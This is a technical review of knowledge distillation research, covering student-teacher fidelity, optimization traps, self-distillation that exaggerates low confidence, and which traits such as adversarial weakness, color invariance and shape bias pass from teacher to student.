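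A student trained for the usual 300 epochs (passes through the data) agreed with its teacher on 78.95% of the training images. After 5,000 epochs, it agreed on 83.3%, but some of that gain may have come from dropping weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, in the long runs. Agreement rose by only about 2 points between 1,000 and 5,000 epochs. At that rate, gaining the remaining 17 points would take more than 30,000 further epochs, and improvements usually shrink as training continues. Switching from stochastic gradient descent, the standard optimizer, to Adam, another popular one, lowered agreement.

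### Starting the student partway to the teacher

In self-distillation at least one perfect solution is known in advance, because the teacher's own final weights give the lowest possible distillation loss. Stanton and colleagues used those weights to test whether the optimizer could find the solution if it started closer. They took the teacher's final weights, θₜ, and a set of random weights, θᵣ, and started the student at a blend of the two:

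θₛ = λ · θₜ + (1 − λ) · θᵣ

When λ is 0 the student starts from random weights, as usual, and when λ is 1 it starts as an exact copy of the teacher. If a weight is 0.8 in the teacher and −0.4 in the random network, it starts at −0.1 in the student for λ = 0.25 and at 0.05 for λ = 0.375. The student then trained on the same images with the same loss as before.

Students that started at λ = 0.25 or below finished with a loss well above the minimum and disagreed with the teacher on many training images. At λ = 0.375, the final loss dropped abruptly to its minimum and agreement jumped to nearly 100%, where it stayed for every higher value tested.

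To see where training had taken the students, the researchers plotted the loss on the plane containing the teacher's weights, the student's starting weights and its final weights. A basin in this plot is a region from which every downhill path leads to the same low place. The students that started at 0 and 0.25 ended in a separate basin, where the lowest loss was higher than in the teacher's. The student that started at 0.375 ended in the teacher's basin.

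The optimizer can therefore find a perfect copy if the student starts close enough to the teacher, even though it fails from a distant start with the same data and network. This is good evidence that neither capacity nor the data stopped the ResNet-20 student from matching its teacher in training. It isn't a practical fix, because anyone who already has the teacher's final weights has no use for a student of the same size. A student that started from the teacher's initial weights agreed with the teacher no more often than one that started at random. The threshold was measured on one small network and one image dataset, and there is no reason to expect it to fall between 0.25 and 0.375 elsewhere.

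### What a trap looks like in a tiny network

It is hard to see what goes wrong during training in a network with millions of weights. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, studied small teachers with a single layer of 2 to 16 hidden neurons. Most of their experiments used ReLU neurons, whose output is zero until the input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. The students had at least as many neurons as their teacher and were trained on large amounts of data. The researchers counted a run as a success only if the student's error fell essentially to zero.

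Many students failed to learn the teacher's function. In nearly every setting, students succeeded most often when the teacher's neurons responded to very different directions in the input, and least often when those directions were nearly the same. Students also succeeded less often when the teacher had more neurons.

The failures took two forms. In some students, a neuron's threshold drifted outside the range of the data, so its output was either zero or a straight line across all the examples and added no bend to the student's function. In others, every threshold stayed within the data, but the neurons were badly arranged. For example, two student neurons might copy the same teacher neuron while another teacher neuron had no counterpart. Moving one of the duplicates toward the unmatched neuron would eventually lower the loss, but the first small steps raise it, and training only takes steps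 that lower it.

The similarity between a student's initial neurons and the teacher's predicted better than chance whether the student would become a perfect copy and whether any of its neurons would be lost beyond the edge of the data. It didn't predict which students would end up in a wrong arrangement. In the simplest case, one neuron copying another, no student succeeded if its output weight started with the wrong sign.

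Making the output weights learn faster and the thresholds learn more slowly raised the success rate, because it gave a neuron time to correct its sign before it drifted away. Using Adam didn't raise the rate, so a remedy for a specific trap can evidently work where a general change of optimizer doesn't. However, these networks are far simpler than a ResNet, and nobody has shown that large students fail for the same reasons.

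### The case for patience

In *Knowledge distillation* (2021), Beyer, Zhai and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion than Stanton and colleagues did the same year. They argued that distillation should be treated as matching a function, and that it works well if the teacher is "consistent" and "patient". Consistent means that teacher and student always see the same version of an image, with the same crop and alterations, whereas the common shortcut is to compute the teacher's outputs once per image and reuse them while the student sees changing crops. Patient means training for far longer than usual. Beyer and colleagues also used mixup to widen the range of inputs.

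The teacher was a very large network, ResNet-152x2, and the student was a ResNet-50, which takes roughly a tenth of the computation. On Flowers102, which has 1,020 training photographs of flowers, the student's accuracy was 77.5% after 1,000 epochs, 92.8% after 10,000 and 96.9% after a million, with no sign of overfitting. On ImageNet, a student trained for 9,600 epochs on teacher outputs computed in advance reached 76.95%, worse than after 1,200 epochs. When the teacher and student received the same inputs, with mixup, the student reached 82.31%.

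They measured accuracy but never agreement. The last column of the table below shows the lowest and highest agreement possible, calculated from the two error rates.

| Collection | Epochs | Student's accuracy | Teacher's accuracy | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 1,000,000 | 96.93% | 97.82% | 94.8–99.1% |
| Pets (37 breeds) | 30,000 | 91.06% | 91.03% | 82.1–99.97% |
| Food101 | 3,000 | 87.20% | 86.24% | 73.4–99.0% |
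| SUN397 (scenes) | 3,000 | 74.26% | 74.22% | 48.5–99.96% |
| ImageNet | 9,600 | 82.31% | 83.0% | 65.3–99.3% |

Beyer and colleagues wrote that "eventually, the teacher will be matched", and their results support this for accuracy. The results guarantee high agreement only on Flowers102, where both networks make very few errors. On SUN397, the student matched its teacher's accuracy but could have disagreed with it on half the images, though it presumably disagreed on far fewer. On Food101, the student was almost one percentage point more accurate than its teacher, so it can't have been an exact copy.

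Stanton and colleagues discuss these results in their paper. They had tried many of the same measures, including giving teacher and student identical inputs, using mixup and training for longer. They found that these improved accuracy but left a large gap between the two networks' predictions. Their measurements are compatible with those of Beyer and colleagues.

The two groups agree that the difficulty lies in optimization. Beyer and colleagues believe that matching a function with many outputs is a much harder optimization problem than fitting fixed labels. They report that Shampoo, an optimizer that uses more information about the shape of the loss, needed only 1,200 epochs to reach the accuracy that took Adam 4,800. Starting the student from weights already trained on another image collection helped in short runs, but after 4,800 epochs that student was slightly behind one started from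 random weights. Longer training helps mostly because the student solves this optimization problem better.

The two groups disagree about what even longer training would achieve. Stanton and colleagues thought it possible but unlikely that their ResNet-20 student would ever match its teacher completely in training. They trained it for 5,000 epochs, which is short by Beyer and colleagues' standards, but the length of an epoch depends on the size of the dataset. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so the student processed about 250 million images. Beyer and colleagues' student matched its teacher on Pets after about 100 million. Too little training is therefore a weak explanation for the ResNet-20 result, though that experiment used no mixup and a much smaller network, and either could matter. None of these studies measured agreement after a million epochs.

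Long distillation also had a different effect in language models. Busbridge and colleagues found that distilling a student on a very large amount of text gave the same result as ordinary training on that much text if they chose the best teacher for that student. With any other teacher, ordinary training eventually gave better results. They don't know why their results differ from Beyer and colleagues', but they list several possible reasons. For example, their students rarely saw the same text twice and had to predict from a large vocabulary in which many next words are plausible.

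### More data than the teacher had

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* varies the amount of data from a small fraction of the teacher's training set to 20 times its size. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 student trained on true labels was 35.4% accurate, and an identical student trained on the teacher's outputs was 25 points more accurate. With the full dataset, the gain shrank to 2 points.

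Across datasets and amounts of training data, students that gained more accuracy from distillation also agreed more with their teachers on test images. The researchers present this as a revision of Stanton and colleagues' finding that fidelity and accuracy can diverge. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a student with a tenth of the data would be far worse than its teacher without distillation, whereas Stanton and colleagues saw accuracy fall as agreement rose only when student and teacher were evenly matched.

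Part of the correlation also comes from accuracy alone, since a student that improves from 35% to 60% accuracy will agree more with a good teacher however it learned. Subtracting the label-trained student's agreement doesn't remove this effect, because that student is less accurate.

Even so, agreement never reached 100%. The most informative runs used nearly six million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, which gave students up to 20 times as much data as the teacher had, all from the same source. As the data grew, agreement on training images and on test images converged to the same value, which was below 100% even when the student was larger than its teacher.

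Once the student matches the teacher as well on new images as on those it trained on, more data of the same kind can't help much. The remaining shortfall is a failure to fit the teacher even on the training images. This result fills a gap in Stanton and colleagues' augmentation tests, which had no large supply of fresh images, and supports their view that optimization limits how closely the student matches the teacher.

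Higher temperatures, however, gave these students better accuracy but lower agreement on the training images. The researchers suggest that temperature changes the course of training by rescaling its steps. They also warn that they hadn't tuned the training settings, which suited their small networks especially badly, and that they applied the same augmentation to every network. Each run lasted only 30 epochs, and a longer schedule might well have raised the level at which the two curves met.

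## How students depart from their teachers in a consistent direction

In self-distillation, students often become more accurate than their teachers, even though they learn from the same images and have no information about the task that the teacher lacked. Their departures from the teacher must therefore tend toward the right answers. Random departures would usually make a student less accurate, because a good teacher's answer is right more often than an alternative picked by chance.

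### Students that beat their teachers

Furlanello and colleagues found some of their clearest gains with DenseNets, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-100. The table gives the percentage of test images misclassified. Each student has the same architecture as its teacher.

| Weights | Teacher | Student, teacher's outputs only | Student, outputs and true labels | Student, wrong classes shuffled | Student, weighted labels |
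|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.68 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| 16.1 million | 17.69 | 16.69 | 16.93 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| 22.4 million | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.50 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| 50.4 million | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.41 | 16.34 | 17.12 |

Students trained only on their teachers' outputs had error rates 0.8 to 1.3 points lower than the teachers did. A second set of students, started from different random weights, had error rates 0.6 to 1.1 points lower. Adding the true labels to the loss reduced the improvement at every size, so the labels can't be its source.

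The last two columns show which part of the teacher's output helps. The shuffled students trained on outputs that kept the teacher's top probability in place but randomly reassigned the others among the remaining classes, which removes any information about which classes look alike. These students still beat their teachers, with between a quarter and three-fifths of the full gain. The weighted students trained on the true labels, with each image counted in proportion to the teacher's top probability for it. This helped the two smaller networks, made no difference to the third and made the largest one worse. Information about similar classes seems to account for much of the gain, but not all of it.

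Self-distillation doesn't always help. On CIFAR-10, three of eight students were slightly worse than their teachers. Two language models predicted the next word better than their teachers did, but only when the loss also included the true words.

A common explanation for why distillation helps, which *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) repeats, is that the teacher removes noise from the labels. This explains why a teacher's outputs can be better targets than the labels, but not how a student can beat the teacher, since a perfect copy would only match it.

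### Confidence, one example at a time

Stanton and colleagues averaged disagreement over many images. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, plotted each example separately to see whether the disagreement had a pattern. For each input, they compared the probabilities that the teacher and student gave to the teacher's top class. They used that class instead of the true one because the student never sees the true label.

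They converted each probability *u* to log[u / (1 − u)], which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. They plotted the teacher's value on the horizontal axis and the student's on the vertical, so a perfect copy would put every point on the diagonal. In nearly all their experiments, they removed the true labels from the student's loss, as Stanton and colleagues had.

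In all 18 image settings, when the teacher had low confidence in its top class for a test image, the student tended to give that class an even lower probability. The effect was strong in some settings and faint in others. The same pattern appeared on the training images in 13 of the 18 settings, even though the student had been trained to match the teacher's probabilities on those images. The effect appeared both when the student and teacher had different architectures and in self-distillation, where they have the same one.

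The researchers also fitted a straight line to the quarter of examples on which the teacher was least confident. A slope above 1 means the student's confidence falls faster than the teacher's. For a ResNet-56 distilled into another ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the slope was 1.26 on training images and 1.22 on test images.

Text classifiers behaved differently. When the teacher's confidence was low, some students' probabilities were far above the teacher's and others far below. When it was high, students' probabilities were often even higher. The slope for the most confident quarter of test examples exceeded 1 in only 7 of 12 settings, and the researchers found no regular pattern in four settings where student and teacher differed in size. Some image classifiers were exceptions too. With MobileNet, a small network, on CIFAR-100 and in three of the four CIFAR-10 settings, students' probabilities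 weren't lower than the teacher's on low-confidence training images but were lower on high-confidence ones.

Part of the pattern on test images may come from plotting probabilities for the teacher's top class. On a hard image, which class the teacher ranks highest is partly luck, so another network would tend to give that class a lower probability. When student and teacher choose different classes, the student's probability for the teacher's class can't exceed one half. Nagarajan and colleagues replotted the test images using the true class, and in many settings the student's shortfall almost disappeared. They also found that the student, which corrects some of the teacher's mistakes and makes new ones, fell short mostly on images that at least one of the two networks got wrong.

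Luck can't be the whole explanation. The ResNet-56 teacher's top class matched the label on 99.97% of CIFAR-100's training images, so luck had almost no part in which class ranked first. Yet on the images where the teacher's confidence was low, the student gave that class even less confidence. The pattern also appeared when a network trained on true labels switched to distillation partway through training, and it weakened when a distilled network switched to true labels. This is good evidence that distillation itself produces much of the exaggeration.

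The consistent direction of these departures matters to anyone who uses a model's probabilities as well as its answers. For example, an engineer who sends predictions to a human reviewer when the teacher's confidence falls below a certain level may need a different threshold for the student.

### Why gradient descent has this effect

Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to gradient descent, the standard training procedure. They prove a result for linear regression, where the model's prediction is a weighted sum of the input's features.

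A linear model's predictions on *n* training examples form a list of *n* numbers. It can be split into *n* separate patterns, or directions, which are the eigenvectors of the matrix XXᵀ, where X holds the training inputs. Each direction has an eigenvalue, λ, which is large when the inputs vary a lot along it. Let *y* be the part of the labels that lies along one direction and *f* the model's prediction along it. If the weights start at zero and the steps are infinitely small, the prediction changes at the rate

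df/dt = λ(y − f)

The gap between prediction and label therefore shrinks exponentially, faster where λ is larger:

f(t) = (1 − exp(−λt)) · y

By time *t*, the model has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of that direction. This fraction approaches 1 in every direction, but training usually ends before it gets close in the weak ones.

Now suppose the teacher trains until time T and a student then starts from zero. The student's target is the teacher's prediction, (1 − exp(−λT)) · y, instead of the label. Its own prediction is

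student(t) = (1 − exp(−λt)) · (1 − exp(−λT)) · y

The student's fraction is the product of two numbers below 1, and both are small in a weak direction. The table shows this for two directions with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1.

| | Strong direction (λ = 1) | Weak direction (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, trained to time 3 | 0.950 | 0.259 |
| Student, trained to time 3 | 0.903 | 0.067 |
| Model trained on the labels to time 2.33 | 0.903 | 0.208 |

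For a fair comparison, the last row shows a model trained on the labels at time 2.33, when it has learned the same fraction of the strong direction as the student. At that point it has learned three times as much of the weak direction.

The theorem states that this always happens. Compare the student with a model trained on the labels at any moment when the two have learned equally much of a stronger direction, and the student will have learned strictly less of a weaker one. To see why, let κ be the weaker eigenvalue divided by the stronger one, so that it lies between 0 and 1. Let *a* and *b* be exp(−λt) and exp(−λT) for the stronger direction. The other model's lead in the weaker direction is then

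aᵏ + bᵏ − (ab)ᵏ − (a + b − ab)ᵏ

where the superscript stands for κ. The numbers *a* and *b* have the same sum as *ab* and *a + b − ab*, but they are closer together. Raising numbers to a power between 0 and 1 gives a curve that flattens as it rises, and on such a curve the pair that is closer together has the larger total. The lead is therefore always positive. In the example it is 0.141, the difference between 0.208 and 0.067.

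The theorem doesn't imply that the student will be more accurate than the comparison model, because that depends on what the weak direction contains. If it contains only noise of size 1, the student picks up less of the noise and has a squared error of 0.0045, against 0.043 for the comparison model. If it contains a real pattern of the same size, the student misses most of it and has a squared error of 0.87, against 0.63 for the comparison model.

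Noise in labels tends to lie in the weak directions, so the researchers used it to connect the theorem to confidence. They randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-100 and trained a ResNet-56 teacher on them. The teacher had low confidence on the images with changed labels, and the student had even lower confidence on them. The student was 72.7% accurate on test images, compared with 69.8% for the teacher. This lead of 2.9 points was larger than the 2.0-point lead with clean labels.

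In the linear case, a student that trained forever would match its teacher exactly, because its factor would reach 1 in every direction. The ResNet-56 student still fell short of its teacher on low-confidence images after training 2.3 times as long as usual. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that it may have needed more time, or that it had settled somewhere from which it could never reach the teacher's function. The second explanation is plausible because Stanton and colleagues' ResNet-20 students ended in a separate basin.

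### Repeated rounds of self-distillation

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, had already proved a related result without gradient descent. Regularization is any restriction that keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. In their setting, training picks the function with the lowest penalty (for instance, the smoothest) among all those whose average squared error on the training labels is within a fixed tolerance. Each later round uses the previous function's predictions as its labels.

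Every round multiplies the part of the labels along each direction by

d / (c + d)

Here *d* is the direction's eigenvalue, which in this setting depends on the penalty as well as the inputs, and *c* is a positive number that the tolerance determines. If *c* stayed at 0.2, one round of training would keep 83% of a direction with an eigenvalue of 1 and 33% of one with an eigenvalue of 0.1. After four rounds, 48% of the first and 1.2% of the second would be left. But *c* rises each round, so the function shrinks even faster and eventually becomes zero everywhere.

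Repeated self-distillation compounds as gradient descent does, but with a different factor. A few rounds can remove noise, but many rounds remove the pattern as well. Mobahi and colleagues first showed this on 11 noisy points from a sine curve. The first round improved the fit, and later rounds flattened it too much. They then trained ResNet and VGG classifiers on CIFAR images for more than ten rounds, whereas Furlanello and colleagues had stopped after three or fewer. Test accuracy rose and then fell, while accuracy on the original training labels dropped, as Mobahi's theory predicts.

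The decline can be avoided. *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance* finds that mixing in the true labels weakens the regularization. In linear regression, *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (2024) proves that further rounds never increase the error if the settings are tuned each time. Many rounds can achieve a lower error than a single round, by a factor that grows with the number of independent directions in the data. Most of the improvement comes from lower variance, meaning the result depends less on the noise in a particular set of labels.

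The two accounts disagree about early stopping. Mobahi and colleagues argue that stopping at a larger training error regularizes differently from self-distillation and doesn't concentrate the function on fewer directions. They trained new networks to match the training loss of each self-distilled network, and test accuracy differed between the two sets. Nagarajan and colleagues reply that this argument doesn't apply to gradient descent, where distillation strengthens the effect of early stopping. Their formula supports this, since the student's fraction is the product of two early-stopping factors.

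*Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) proposes that the gains over several rounds come from each teacher's predictions being less certain and more varied than the last one's. This alternative explanation fits the falling confidence in the image settings without relying on directions in the data. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that some students trained on uniform targets matched or beat distilled ones, which also suggests that softer targets can help whatever they contain.

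### Which networks the researchers checked

Nagarajan and colleagues looked for the predicted bias in three small models. The first was a linear model on 5,000 random features, trained on 128 handwritten digits, a quarter of them mislabeled. The second was a two-layer network trained on 128 correctly labeled digits. The largest was a three-layer convolutional network, a standard design for images, trained on 8,192 CIFAR-10 photographs. All three used the ordinary cross-entropy loss and normal step sizes, which the theorem doesn't cover.

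For each model, the researchers picked random pairs of directions and tracked the first layer's weights along them during training. In nearly every pair, the student's weights approached their final value along the stronger direction first, and this tendency was more marked in the student than in the teacher. The evidence from deeper layers was weaker. The effect appeared in all but one pair in the two-layer network, but in the convolutional network eight pairs showed it and four showed the reverse.

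The researchers didn't track directions in the ResNets and text classifiers, where they got most of their evidence on confidence. In the small models, the teacher and student also started with the same weights, an advantage students don't usually have. The explanation is well supported for small networks and plausible for larger ones.

The bias should improve a student's accuracy only when the teacher has fitted noise. In eight self-distillation settings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the student always beat its teacher, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. On ImageNet, student and teacher both scored 69.35%. In six self-distillation settings on text, the student beat its teacher in one, matched it in one and did worse in four. Exaggerated confidence is therefore not enough to make a student more accurate.

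Nagarajan and colleagues think that whether distillation helps depends largely on how accurate the teacher is on its own training data. The ImageNet teacher got only 78% of its training images right, so it may not have finished learning some useful directions, and its student would learn even less of them. To test this, they trained one ResNet-56 until it classified all of CIFAR-100's training images correctly and another until it classified only half of them correctly. Distillation helped the first teacher's student and hurt the second's. Switching the students to the true labels midway through training hurt the first student and helped the second. This is strong evidence, though the accuracy a teacher needs varies between datasets. Distillation still worked well on CIFAR-100 when the teacher got 4% of its training images wrong, but on Tiny-ImageNet the true labels helped even when the teacher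 got only about 2% wrong.

### When the teacher is much stronger

Departures usually hurt the student's performance more when the teacher is much better than the student would be if trained alone. Nagarajan and colleagues distilled ResNet-56 teachers into smaller networks on CIFAR-100.

| Student | Accuracy with true labels | Accuracy after distillation | Teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 67.5% | 70.9% | 72.5% |
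| MobileNet | 54.3% | 62.4% | 72.5% |

Both students gained from the teacher, but an exact copy would have gained more. The MobileNet student's departures from the teacher lowered its score by a net 10 points. Some of them may have helped, but the experiment can't separate those from the rest.

Stanton and colleagues also found that fidelity and accuracy rose together when the teacher was an ensemble, but the gap between student and teacher stayed so large that the student with higher fidelity wasn't always more accurate. In *Revisit the Essence of Distilling Knowledge through Calibration*, Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024) discuss cases of "capacity mismatch", in which students do poorly with a better teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found the same with language models.

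Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2024) take a more favorable view of low fidelity in *Why does Knowledge Distillation Work?*, concluding that it is a natural result and not a defect. They distilled pairs of ResNet-50 teachers into a smaller ResNet-18 and varied how strongly they altered the training images for each network. They also measured how much the two teachers' attention maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer, overlapped. With stronger alterations, the maps overlapped less and the student agreed less with its teachers during training, but it was more accurate on new images. On CIFAR-100, the student's accuracy rose from 79.5% to 82.0% while its agreement fell from 95% to 85%. They conclude that varied teachers give the student a broader view of each image.

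The numbers don't fit that explanation very well. When Guo and colleagues strengthened the alterations for the student alone, its agreement with its teachers fell from 95% to 79%, but the overlap between the teachers' maps hardly changed (from 0.59 to 0.56). The student probably matched its teachers less often because the altered images were harder to match, a difficulty Stanton and colleagues had already observed. The gain on ImageNet was also small, from 69.0% to 69.2%.

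To test whether the teachers' differences cause the low fidelity, Guo and colleagues then showed one teacher the left half of each image and the other the right half. In all 24 settings, the teachers' maps overlapped less and the student's agreement dropped. But halving the images also takes away information each teacher needs, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the teachers' differences. The student also overfit more in 19 of the 24 settings, where the gap between its accuracy on training images and on new ones grew.

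## Which properties pass through the teacher's outputs

A student can learn from a teacher's outputs about things that never appear in the distillation data. The oldest example is a student that learned to recognize handwritten digits without ever seeing a 3. It misclassified 206 of the 10,000 test digits, including 133 of the 1,010 examples of 3, so it recognized 87% of the 3s. When Hinton and colleagues raised its bias toward answering "3", the errors on 3s fell to 14 and the total to 109, though errors on the other nine digits rose from 73 to 95.

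A harsher version of the experiment used only 7s and 8s as distillation data. The student got 47.3% of the test digits wrong, and 13.2% after the researchers lowered its biases for 7 and 8. A student that could recognize only 7s and 8s would have got about 80% wrong, because they make up about a fifth of the test digits. The researchers tuned these biases on the test set too, but even the unadjusted students had learned a lot about digits they never saw.

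Hinton and colleagues also thought their student had learned from the teacher how to handle shifted digits. The teacher had trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, but the student hadn't. They inferred the student's ability from its accuracy on ordinary test images and didn't test it on shifted ones. Later researchers tested such traits directly.

### Traits that image classifiers pass on

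The broadest set of tests comes from Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* For each test, they trained a teacher, a distilled student, and a control student with the same architecture that learned only from the true labels. They compared three kinds of distillation, each combined with training on the true labels. The first matched the teacher's output probabilities. The second, called Hint, matched the activations of a middle layer. The third, contrastive representation distillation (CRD), used the last hidden layer and pulled the student's representation of an image toward the teacher's representation of the same image and away from those of images in other classes.

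The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 teacher and ResNet-18 students on ImageNet, in percent.

| | Control student | Outputs matched | Middle layer matched | Last hidden layer matched | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled by images that fool the teacher | 44.2 | 52.0 | 48.3 | 50.5 | 100 |
| Same answer after a color change | 71.3 | 82.1 | 72.2 | 79.4 | 92.5 |
| Same answer after a color change, ordinary teacher | 71.3 | 74.0 | 72.4 | 71.3 | not reported |
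| Decisions based on shape | 21 | 50 | 24 | 25 | 81 |

The first row concerns adversarial images, which look normal to people but contain tiny changes that make a network answer wrongly. The researchers made them by nudging each pixel in the direction that most increased the teacher's loss, and kept only those that fooled the teacher. An exact copy of the teacher would therefore get all of them wrong. Matching the teacher's outputs closed about a seventh of the gap between the control student and an exact copy.

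VGG-11 students distilled from a VGG-19 teacher picked up its weaknesses to adversarial images. Images designed against the teacher fooled the student that matched its outputs 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.3% for the control student. Distillation hadn't simply made the student easier to fool, because images designed against an unrelated ResNet-18 fooled the two at similar rates, 70.5% and 69.0%. Higher accuracy wasn't the cause either, because distilled students that were no more accurate than the control were still fooled more often by the teacher's adversarial images.

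The second row measures color invariance, which is how often a network gives the same answer to an image before and after its colors are changed. The student never saw a recolored image, but matching the outputs of a teacher trained on them closed about half the gap between their scores. With a teacher that hadn't trained on recolored images, the student's score rose by only 2.7 points instead of 10.8. Soft labels made by adding random noise to the true labels also raised the score only slightly. Most of the gain must therefore come from the first teacher's color training rather than from distillation in general.

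A student's shape bias depends heavily on the weight of the teacher term. In a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, both "cat" and "elephant" count as correct answers, and shape bias is the share of a network's correct answers that follow the outline. The teacher had trained on photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, so it relied mostly on shape. The student that matched its outputs reached a shape bias of 50% with a high weight on the teacher term, but only 26% with a low one. The high weight also lowered the student's accuracy to 61.5%, compared with 70.0% for the control and 60.2% for the teacher. Tuning the weight for accuracy therefore also changes how much of the teacher's other behavior the student takes on.

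The researchers also compared maps of the image regions that most affected each network's answer. For all three methods, the distilled student's map was closer to the teacher's than the control's was on more than half of 5,000 test images, though the effect was smallest for Hint. This comparison doesn't measure how close the maps were, since a tiny advantage on every image would give a perfect score. Students trained to match the teacher's outputs or last hidden layer also picked up its invariance to cropping and small shifts. In an experiment on faces, a student took on its teacher's uneven accuracy across racial groups.

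### Familiar and unfamiliar images

These results seem to contradict those of Stanton and colleagues, whose control students often agreed with a teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Ojha and colleagues found the same on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but not on images that neither network had trained on, such as sketches and silhouettes. The table shows top-1 agreement between a VGG-19 teacher and ResNet-18 students. The last column is the share of the control's disagreement with the teacher that distillation removed.

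| Images | Control student | Student matching outputs | Gain in points | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.6% | 77.2% | 1.6 | 7% |
| Sketches | 33.6% | 37.6% | 3.9 | 6% |
| Edge drawings | 26.3% | 31.3% | 5.0 | 7% |
| Shape and texture in conflict | 22.8% | 29.3% | 6.5 | 8% |
| Repainted photographs | 21.7% | 28.8% | 7.1 | 9% |
| Silhouettes | 12.8% | 31.3% | 18.4 | 21% |

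Ojha and colleagues suggested that agreement may have more room to grow on unfamiliar images, and the last column supports this. Distillation removed 6% to 9% of the disagreement on every kind of image except silhouettes, where the two runs differed widely. With a pair of Swin transformers, it removed 5% on ordinary photographs and 6% to 16% on the other kinds of image.

On ordinary photographs, the true labels already lead both networks to the same answers, so the teacher's outputs can change little. The labels give much less guidance on silhouettes, so two networks can differ a great deal and the teacher's influence is easier to detect. That influence is still modest, since the distilled ResNet-18 disagreed with its teacher on more than 60% of the sketches. A trait can therefore pass to a student that is a poor copy overall.

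### What a probability reveals about the decision boundary

Ojha and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why a teacher's answers to ordinary images contain information about its answers to recolored ones. A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a network's top answer changes. A true label shows only which side of the boundary an input should be on, while the teacher's probabilities also show something about the input's distance from it.

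For a linear classifier with two classes, this is exact. Take a teacher with two input features that computes

z = 2x₁ + x₂ − 2

and gives class 1 the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The boundary is the line where z = 0, and a point's distance from it is |z| divided by √5, the length of the weight vector (2, 1). The probability determines z, so it also determines the distance, up to a scale that is the same for every point.

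| Input (x₁, x₂) | z | Probability of class 1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −2 | 0.119 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.881 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 0.953 | 1 |

A student with unknown weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b that matches all three probabilities must satisfy three equations:

b = −2

2w₁ + b = 2

2w₁ + w₂ + b = 3

The only solution is w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1 and b = −2, which is the teacher. A control student that learns only from the labels has many solutions. For example, a boundary at x₁ = 1 gets all three labels right. On a new input, (0, 3), the teacher and its student compute z = 1 and predict class 1, while this control student predicts class 0. In general, a linear teacher with m features has m weights and a bias, so m + 1 independent examples determine it. With two features, "independent" means that the three points don't lie on one line.

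With fewer examples, the student learns only part of the teacher. Suppose it sees only (0, 0) and (2, 0). Both have x₂ = 0, so no training step changes w₂. A student that starts at zero ends with its boundary at x₁ = 1, like the control student. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* proves that, in general, a student that starts at zero recovers the part of the teacher's weights that lies in directions the training inputs cover. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) extends this to students that start elsewhere, which keep their initial weights in the uncovered directions.

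The proof doesn't apply to deep networks. A deep network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, so the training images may not determine the teacher's function. Stanton and colleagues' student networks often failed to match the teacher even on those images. The decision boundary is also curved, and a probability no longer gives the exact distance to it.

Ojha and colleagues therefore measured how close the boundaries were. They trained a small convolutional network on three kinds of digits: ordinary gray ones, digits on colored backgrounds, and digits pasted onto photographs. They then distilled it into a network with the same architecture, using only the gray digits. To compare two networks, they picked three images and measured how much the networks' answers overlapped across the plane through them. The score is 1 when the answers match everywhere, and they averaged it over 50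 sets of three images.

| Digits | Boundary similarity, control | Boundary similarity, distilled | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | 0.911 | 0.934 | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Colored background | 0.416 | 0.671 | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| Photograph background | 0.469 | 0.587 | 56.1% | 67.9% |

On colored digits, the distilled student's decision boundary was much closer to the teacher's, but still far from identical. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) introduced this method of comparison in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* and found that distillation brought the boundaries closer for almost every teacher and student they paired on small photographs. Their control networks started from the same weights as the students, so the initial weights can't explain the difference.

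The linear argument can't explain the result with colored digits. Every pixel of a gray image has equal amounts of red, green and blue, so no number of gray digits could reveal how a linear teacher weighs red against blue. Ojha and colleagues think the teacher had learned to rely on features that don't depend on color, such as shape, and that the student learned these from the teacher's outputs on gray digits. That is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

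### When architecture gets in the way

In Ojha and colleagues' experiments, properties mostly failed to transfer from a transformer teacher, which uses attention to combine information from across an image, to a convolutional student, which scans the image with small filters. Adversarial images that fooled a vision transformer also fooled a control ResNet-18 21.9% of the time and distilled ones 21.6% to 23.5% of the time. The same transformer had a shape bias of 61.5%, but its students scored 20% to 22%, close to the control's 21%. A Swin teacher raised its student's color invariance by only about two points, even for strong color changes, where a convolutional teacher had raised it by more than 15.

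The weak transfer from the vision transformer is more likely due to architecture than to the low weight its outputs had in the student's loss, because the VGG-11 students used the same loss weighting and still picked up their teacher's adversarial weaknesses. Somepalli and colleagues found that convolutional networks of different designs have similar decision boundaries, while those of vision transformers are noticeably different.

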